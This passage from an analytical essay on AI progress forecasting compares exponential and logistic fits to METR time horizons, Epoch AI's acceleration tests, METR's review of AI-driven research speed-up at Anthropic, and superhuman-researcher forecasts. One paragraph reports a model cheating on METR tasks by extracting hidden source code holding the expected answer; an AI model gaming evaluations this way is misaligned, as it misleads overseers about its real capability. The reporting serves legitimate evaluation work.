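| 3 | 64 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.1 |
| 4 | 256 minutes | 204 minutes | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 minutes | 506 minutes | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4,096 minutes | 804 minutes | 5.1 |
| 7 | 16,384 minutes | 943 minutes | 17 |

According to METR (2026), the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The two curves don't differ by that much until year 5, when the logistic curve reaches its inflection. Any such pair differs by about a factor of two at the inflection, because the exponential is about 1 + E/K times the logistic, where E is the exponential's level and K is the ceiling. A record that started earlier would not help, since the curves are almost identical in their early years. Two years after the inflection, the logistic curve gives a horizon of 16 hours and the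 exponential gives nearly seven working weeks.

Errors partly cancel when two models take the same tasks, so METR can compare two models somewhat more precisely than it can measure either one. That makes a slowdown a little easier to detect, but the comparison still depends on a small number of models.

The result also depends on whether one measures errors in minutes or in logarithms of minutes. Suppose a curve misses a three-hour horizon by 20% and a four-minute horizon by half. Measured in minutes, the misses are 36 and 2, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the fit. With logarithms, the miss on the four-minute horizon is larger, and the early models count as much as the late ones.

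### METR's time-horizon series

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in METR's original paper that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR introduced a new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). With these updates, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

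The values up to February 2026 in the table below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The value for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information.

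| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The doubling times shrink partly because of where each period starts, which makes growth look like it is steadily accelerating. GPT-4 was far ahead of its predecessor, and a year later Claude 3 Opus still had a horizon of about four minutes. The horizon doubled about every 4.6 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, but about every 3.1 months from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, because the later start leaves out the flat year after GPT-4.

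In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours in February, and Lee gives 12 hours in April. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, so it hardly changes a trend that spans more than seven doublings.

Random error is a bigger problem. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

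By May 2026, models had effectively reached the limit of what the suite could measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Mythos Preview was at about 16 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of the suite's 31 long tasks.

A month later, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

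*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR's next major update, adds tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that the horizon continues to double about every 3.6 months. The series therefore still looks exponential, but part of the recent trend depends on new tasks whose human completion times are partly estimates.

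### The case for a sigmoid

The most detailed challenge to METR's exponential came in February 2026 from Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection fell on 6 June 2025. METR's own logistic fit had put the inflection far in the future.

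METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the newest models. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the horizon measured in hours rose in a nearly straight line, as a logistic curve does around its inflection.

The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR didn't, and the logistic formula has an extra constant to adjust. They also tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

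Their second model explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits the horizon h into two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. Each part follows its own logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without such training. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fitted curves have inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base capability was levelling off while reasoning kept the total rising, so the total will plateau unless there is another breakthrough.

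Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which several evenly spaced logistic curves are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially at first and reaches a plateau after the last inflection. In between, its percentage growth falls each time one of the curves levels off. Percentage growth never rises, so the simplified version cannot explain why growth sped up in 2024. The fitted model can explain the speedup because it adds reasoning as a new factor, which earlier AI models lacked.

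This model's error was 204 with logistic components and 2,875 with exponential components, but the comparison is weak evidence that logistic growth describes the horizons better than exponential growth. The exponential version becomes METR's simple curve if γ₂ is close to zero, so its best possible error cannot be much above METR's 340. Its much higher actual error must come from how Ge and colleagues fitted the model, which was by maximising the likelihood of results on individual tasks.

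Ge and colleagues present this as an alternative to continued exponential growth, which they call plausible. They say their aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

### How the forecasts fared

The simple logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection, which falls in June 2025. If the best time horizon at that point was no more than the three hours METR later estimated for GPT-5, the curve's ceiling is at most about six hours. The table compares this limit with two exponentials that start from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025.

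| Date | Logistic ceiling | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | At most 6 hours | 5.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 12 hours |
| April 2026 | At most 6 hours | 6.6 hours | 12 hours | About 16 hours |
| September 2026 | At most 6 hours | 11 hours | 29 hours | About 40 hours |

Opus 4.6's result alone did not rule out the simple logistic curve, because its confidence interval extended down to five hours. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are much harder to reconcile with that curve. But METR's original seven-month doubling was also too slow, and its forecast for September was too low by a factor of almost four. The two-component model gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so its forecasts were also too low even before the plateau it predicted.

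Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

Neither side of this dispute fitted the curve that starts exponential and then turns logarithmic. Suppose the horizon had doubled every four months until it reached 12 hours in February 2026, and growth had then turned logarithmic. By September, the horizon would have reached about 22 hours, compared with 40 if growth had stayed exponential. GPT-6 Astra's result of a working week, or about 40 hours, favours the exponential, but the two predictions differ by less than METR's usual error. A turn that began in the summer of 2026 would be even harder to detect.

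### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the sigmoid paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which argues that people usually expect exponential growth to end sooner than it does. Forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise, but in many countries the rates kept falling. Alexander puts the sigmoid paper first among these examples, with a chart that compares its curve with the next model released.

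He recommends understanding what drives a trend before forecasting when it will end. An epidemiologist can use how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it to predict when an epidemic will slow. An engineer could have estimated a ramjet's top speed, and an economist could have seen that no government would pay for the next technology. AI forecasters know how long data centres take to build and what they cost, but they don't know why scaling works or whether it might stop working.

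Alexander suggests Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the process. This is the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within another *x* years is *x*/(*a* + *x*). Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so *a* is 7 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or about 22%.

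But the result depends on what counts as the trend. Progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the faster trend was only about 20 months old when Alexander wrote. The same formula gives a 55% chance that it would end within two years. Lindy's law could therefore support both a continuation of the trend since 2019 and an early end to the recent, faster pace.

Alexander's airspeed example is also closer to the sigmoid paper than his criticism suggests. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each went through an S-curve, and the record kept rising because new technologies replaced old ones. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h when nobody developed a successor to the ramjet. Ge and colleagues describe AI in much the same way, with reasoning taking over from pretraining.

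OpenAI has since published a chart that partly tests this description. It shows its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after its initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. That supports the idea that base capability had stalled and that reasoning and other later training produced most of the progress. However, perplexity improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2, whereas a logistic curve that has flattened does not start to rise again. Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

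Ge and colleagues said that exponential growth would need a new breakthrough, and the renewed gains can count as one. Their general warning therefore still stands, but it is hard to test, because any later progress can count as another breakthrough. They are also still correct that past data can't rule out a coming plateau, though this was equally true in 2021. Their estimate that the inflection had already passed now looks wrong. Alexander was right about that estimate, but his rule of thumb doesn't give a reliable date for a slowdown either.

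### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight formulas to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbolic curve. A formula with more constants usually fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged each one by how well it predicted scores that were not used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the formulas to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the remaining observations one at a time, refitting the formulas and predicting again after each. It judged the formulas mainly by their average error over the six months following each fit.

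On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, perhaps because companies have not focused their recent training on its restricted conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

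Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four versions of the data:

- models that set a record on release
- the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on a line drawn between successive records, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress

The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also removed single observations, or blocks of days, to see whether a different formula would perform best. On each measure that had sped up, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show which curve progress now follows.

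None of the eight formulas levels off towards a ceiling, though two allow the slope to fall at a break. The test did not include a logarithmic curve or the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues proposed.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a separate Epoch AI analysis with data up to December 2025, placed the break in April 2024. After that, the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year, 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, 8 points a year is a doubling every 7.5 months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months. These doubling times are close to METR's original and more recent figures, respectively. But both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

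Since the break, the ECI has risen at a roughly steady pace. Epoch AI more recently put the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was close to the ECI trend, even though its time horizon caused alarm.

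The ECI evidence supports one change of slope in 2024, followed by roughly linear growth. If growth were accelerating continuously, as in the models of research feedback, the slope would keep rising, and public scores show at most a hint of that.

### A temporary speed-up?

The acceleration of 2024 coincided with several changes in how companies trained and ran their models, including more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes because they happened within a few months of one another.

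This timing supports an objection to extending the faster trend. Companies could scale up RL with little extra compute only while it made up a small share of training compute, according to Ord's figures. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as a company's total compute.

As an invented example, suppose older sources of progress add 8 ECI points a year and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4. While RL compute grows a hundredfold a year, progress is 16 points a year. When its growth falls to fivefold a year, RL adds only 2.8 points, and total progress drops by about a third to roughly 11 points a year, still above the 8 points from older sources alone. The same data could therefore reflect a slope that is higher for two or three years, not a permanent change.

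Early in 2026, it was reasonable to expect this slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, it had not appeared in METR's or Epoch AI's figures. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because the slowdown could still come in 2027 and other sources of progress may have offset it. Those sources might include OpenAI's renewed progress in pretraining and AI's own contribution to research, which could last longer than the gains from a single new method.

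### Limits of public tests

Companies don't publish results for all their models. Mowshowitz notes that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the underlying pace (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But METR's assessment at Anthropic, which included unreleased models, found progress about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

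The tests also favour work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning relies on such checks, so companies can train models most effectively on the same kinds of task that benchmarks use. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which companies specifically train for. Solving one or two more tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably.

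In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR itself had listed several ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work. For example, the tasks rarely penalize mistakes and never require a model to work with others. These differences mainly affect what a given horizon means in practice. They would distort the shape of the curve only if models were improving at a different pace on realistic work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the pace is different.

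METR's November update addresses part of this criticism by including tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show that models are weaker at such work, but one set of results can't show how fast they are improving.

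Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of almost five hours but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Extending the fitted curve through those two points gives a 95% horizon of under two minutes. METR's curve is too imprecise for that figure to mean much, but it illustrates how little one can infer about reliability from a 50% horizon. Witkin notes that over the longer run the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one, so the choice of success rate affects the level much more than the shape.

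Ceilings are the hardest to detect. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours lies close to an exponential with a four-month doubling time. A logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 80 hours would have given about 27 hours, a difference well within METR's usual error. That curve would not reach its inflection point until about four months later, around January 2027.

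## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Their internal records can therefore show a change of pace earlier than public tests do, and can also show how well AI performs on a company's own work. In autumn 2026, METR examined Anthropic's records and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI and Google published data on tasks from their own work, on which AI did much worse than the public trends imply. These findings are evidence about the shape of growth, but they provide little evidence about which developer leads.

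### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. They also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

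Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

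Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

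Outsiders can examine METR's benchmark chart, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest of the evidence more than METR considers ideal. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic, who could see everything, were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence into one picture.

### A doubling on Anthropic's index

The main published figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that the models gained about as much in the year after October 2025 as in the two years before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimates the recent trend from METR's chart at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier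 period, close to the public ECI trend since 2024.

METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If capability had jumped once at Mythos Preview and nothing else had changed, later models would lie on a line parallel to the old one. The unreleased models rise more steeply than that, which is evidence against a single jump. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, Infobae reports.

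A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. In an informal analysis done with an AI model's help, the forum user dprkay left out Anthropic's Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. Whether growth jumped or accelerated affects any forecast, because a jump might not happen again the next year.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about, for example, how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The spacing of the ECI scale is partly a convention, and it affects how much progress appears to have sped up.

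When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined figure the less reliable of the two. The earlier pace has a large effect on the ratio. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 20 points a year before October 2025, the recent 29 points a year would be an acceleration of only 1.45.

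The doubling may also be specific to Anthropic. OpenAI's internal index rises by 16.4 points a year and shows no comparable change, but the two companies use different benchmarks, so their points may not be equivalent.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, those whose results a program or a language model can grade. This judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate might be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, as parts of the evidence suggest, or if the index understates practical effects, as it sometimes has. It might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

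### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which makes the result more surprising. In the research-feedback equation, diminishing returns mean that research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Doubling the pace without faster growth in compute therefore requires a large increase in some other input, and AI labour is the obvious candidate.

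METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no common view. The table shows what different answers would mean for the pace that AI's contribution alone would produce, compared with the earlier rate:

| Total pace | If AI accounts for 50% of the increase | If AI accounts for 80% |
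|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

The first row would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The middle row, with AI at 80%, is much further from what forecasters expected.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic is therefore still in the growth models' mixed phase, in which people and AI do the research together, and its current pace is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did the research without people.

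### Twelve-fold productivity

In October, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even if every answer were accurate, this would not mean that progress was 12 times as fast.

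Part of the difference comes from what people do with the time they save. In a survey of how people use AI tools, METR (2026) distinguishes speed, or how much less time tasks take, from the value of the work. The two can differ because AI leads people to do extra tasks that would not have been worth their time before. One Anthropic researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. If the best idea is worth 1, the second best 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, a researcher who used to test one idea a week and now tests twelve is 12 times as fast but produces only 3.1 times the value.

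Other work then becomes the bottleneck. Kwa, a METR researcher, modelled how much Anthropic's increased code output speeds up its research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A reader of his essay pointed out that if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the time, even instant coding could at most double research output. Researchers who prepare an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips, and then for a training run to finish.

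The poll and METR's estimate can therefore both be correct. A twelvefold increase in productivity is about 3.6 doublings. If those doublings produced the whole twofold increase in the pace of progress, each made progress only about 21% faster. On these numbers, another doubling of productivity would raise the pace from 2 to about 2.4 times the original rate.

Staff surveys are unreliable in the other direction too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited an employee survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was little evidence either way about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people judge such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

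### The August risk report

In the public version of its next risk report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

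A factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to capability thresholds. Under the policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

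In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The baseline is also disputable. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. If some earlier stretch was faster than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would fall short of the policy's threshold.

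### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It also saw no strongly diminishing returns, and concluded that there is a considerable risk of further acceleration. METR is not confident in this conclusion because its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information, according to the report's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German.

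The finding makes it less likely that growth will slow soon, but it is little help in predicting a later slowdown. Spending limits, the need for new chip factories and shortages of text would mostly start to matter between 2027 and 2030, according to the estimates in the section on compute.

### Horizons of minutes at OpenAI and Google

The second body of evidence comes from work inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published its data in a follow-up to *Research acceleration*, its account of progress towards automated research, and Google published its data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model. The technology writer Ramez Naam compared both with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. An estimate that converts ECI scores into time horizons gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best available model on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's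 internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. For comparison, METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks in late 2025.

Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. He also finds that the gap between the charts and real work is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He does not blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models.

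One of the three objections he lists from critics is that the ECI may not be the best measure. The 26.7 hours is converted from another scale, and it looks high. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after that date, has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are usually much shorter. If Astra's 80% horizon is between a fifth and an eleventh of its 50% horizon, it is about 3.6 to 8 hours. That is still 18 to 40 times OpenAI's internal 12 minutes, so a better conversion would shrink the gap but not close it.

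Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's work with the best model from any company. But it cannot explain the gaps Naam found after matching each company's internal figure with the estimate for its own model, which were 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Anthropic's lead might account for the factor of four between the 133-fold and 33-fold gaps, which is about eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

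The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than it might seem. Some tasks in real work fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or a nonsensical request. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On METR's type of curve, raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by the same factor as raising it from 50% to 80%. For Opus 4.5 that factor was about 11, so its 80% horizon would fall from 27 minutes to two and a half. If 17.5% of tasks were impossible, the horizon would shrink about 35-fold, slightly more than OpenAI's whole gap. Above 20%, no model could have an 80% horizon.

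This calculation uses the curve of a single model, and the effect is smaller for a model whose success rate falls more steeply with task length. Still, it shows that an 80% horizon is easily distorted as a measure of everyday work. OpenAI's 12 minutes could be due to a weak model or to a moderate number of badly posed tasks.

Impossible tasks don't explain the slow growth. If their share stays the same, they shorten every model's horizon by about the same factor and don't affect the doubling time. If the models really are improving quickly, a more likely explanation is that staff give them harder work as they get better. Tasks of the same length would then be harder in October than in June. Otherwise the slow growth is real, and capability on ordinary research work is rising more slowly than benchmark scores.

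METR's assessment does not contradict this, because it concerns the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam's main comparison concerns the level reached on everyday tasks at two other companies. Anthropic has not published comparable data on its own work. Naam calls this omission irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

### The AI Futures forecast

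Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, revised its predictions. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which matches the middle row of the table above. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

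The forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the group member who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive during 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the group calls for one.

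| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point adds more to research speed than the last, at a steadily rising rate | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in staff productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
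| The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Only the full model lets automation accelerate progress further, while the others mostly extend existing trends. An early date therefore doesn't require an explosive feedback loop, provided the recent pace is real and lasts. The full model's date moves later if the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, because that implies slower growth than the typical case, which has a 1.7-fold speed-up in November.

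The methods agree partly because they share evidence. METR's report was the largest influence on the forecasts, and several of the methods use Anthropic's figures or its staff's answers. None uses measurements of everyday work at OpenAI or Google. The 1.7 comes from an uncertain estimate and a guess. If the total pace were 1.3 and half of the increase were due to AI, the speed-up would be 1.15, and there would be little reason to move the forecast. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the topic is urgent and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn their main conclusions. They have not settled why their earlier model was wrong.

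Comparisons with the *AI 2027* scenario depend heavily on the measure used. Lifland and colleagues find that the AI-driven speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons are more than 110 times longer than those measured inside OpenAI and Google. Both could be right if AI does well at the tasks that limit the pace of research but still fails at many ordinary ones.

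### The curves that remain possible

A doubled pace from October 2025 to October 2026 is hard to square with the view that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks slowed during that year. It leaves the next year open. All the paths in this table start from 15 points a year on Anthropic's index and gain about 29 points in the first year:

| After October 2025 | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
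| The pace nearly doubles once and stays there | 29 points | 29 points |
| The pace rises steadily, from 15 points a year to 43 and beyond | 29 points | 57 points |
| The index jumps by 4.5 points, and the pace is 1.63 times the old one | 29 points | 24 points |
| The pace nearly doubles, then growth turns logarithmic in October 2026 | 29 points | 20 points |

The first path requires only a single change in how Anthropic works. The second resembles the early stage of a research-feedback loop, and Cotra's warning of superintelligence within a year assumes this kind of compounding acceleration. Scores from within the first year could in principle distinguish the two paths, but Anthropic has few models and their scores are uncertain. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with public data.

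The internal horizons at OpenAI and Google are also consistent with capability growing quickly on tasks that are easy to check and slowly on everything else. They do not show that growth has recently become logarithmic. If OpenAI's horizon had been doubling every four months and the change had come in June, the horizon would still have grown 1.7-fold by October, compared with 2-fold without the change. Much less than 1.7-fold growth would mean that horizons on everyday work had been rising slowly for some time, or that the tasks had become harder.

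## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. These records show how quickly rivals have caught up, but they are weak evidence about the shape of the growth curve.

### First place since 2023

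Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed 17 times from then until June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

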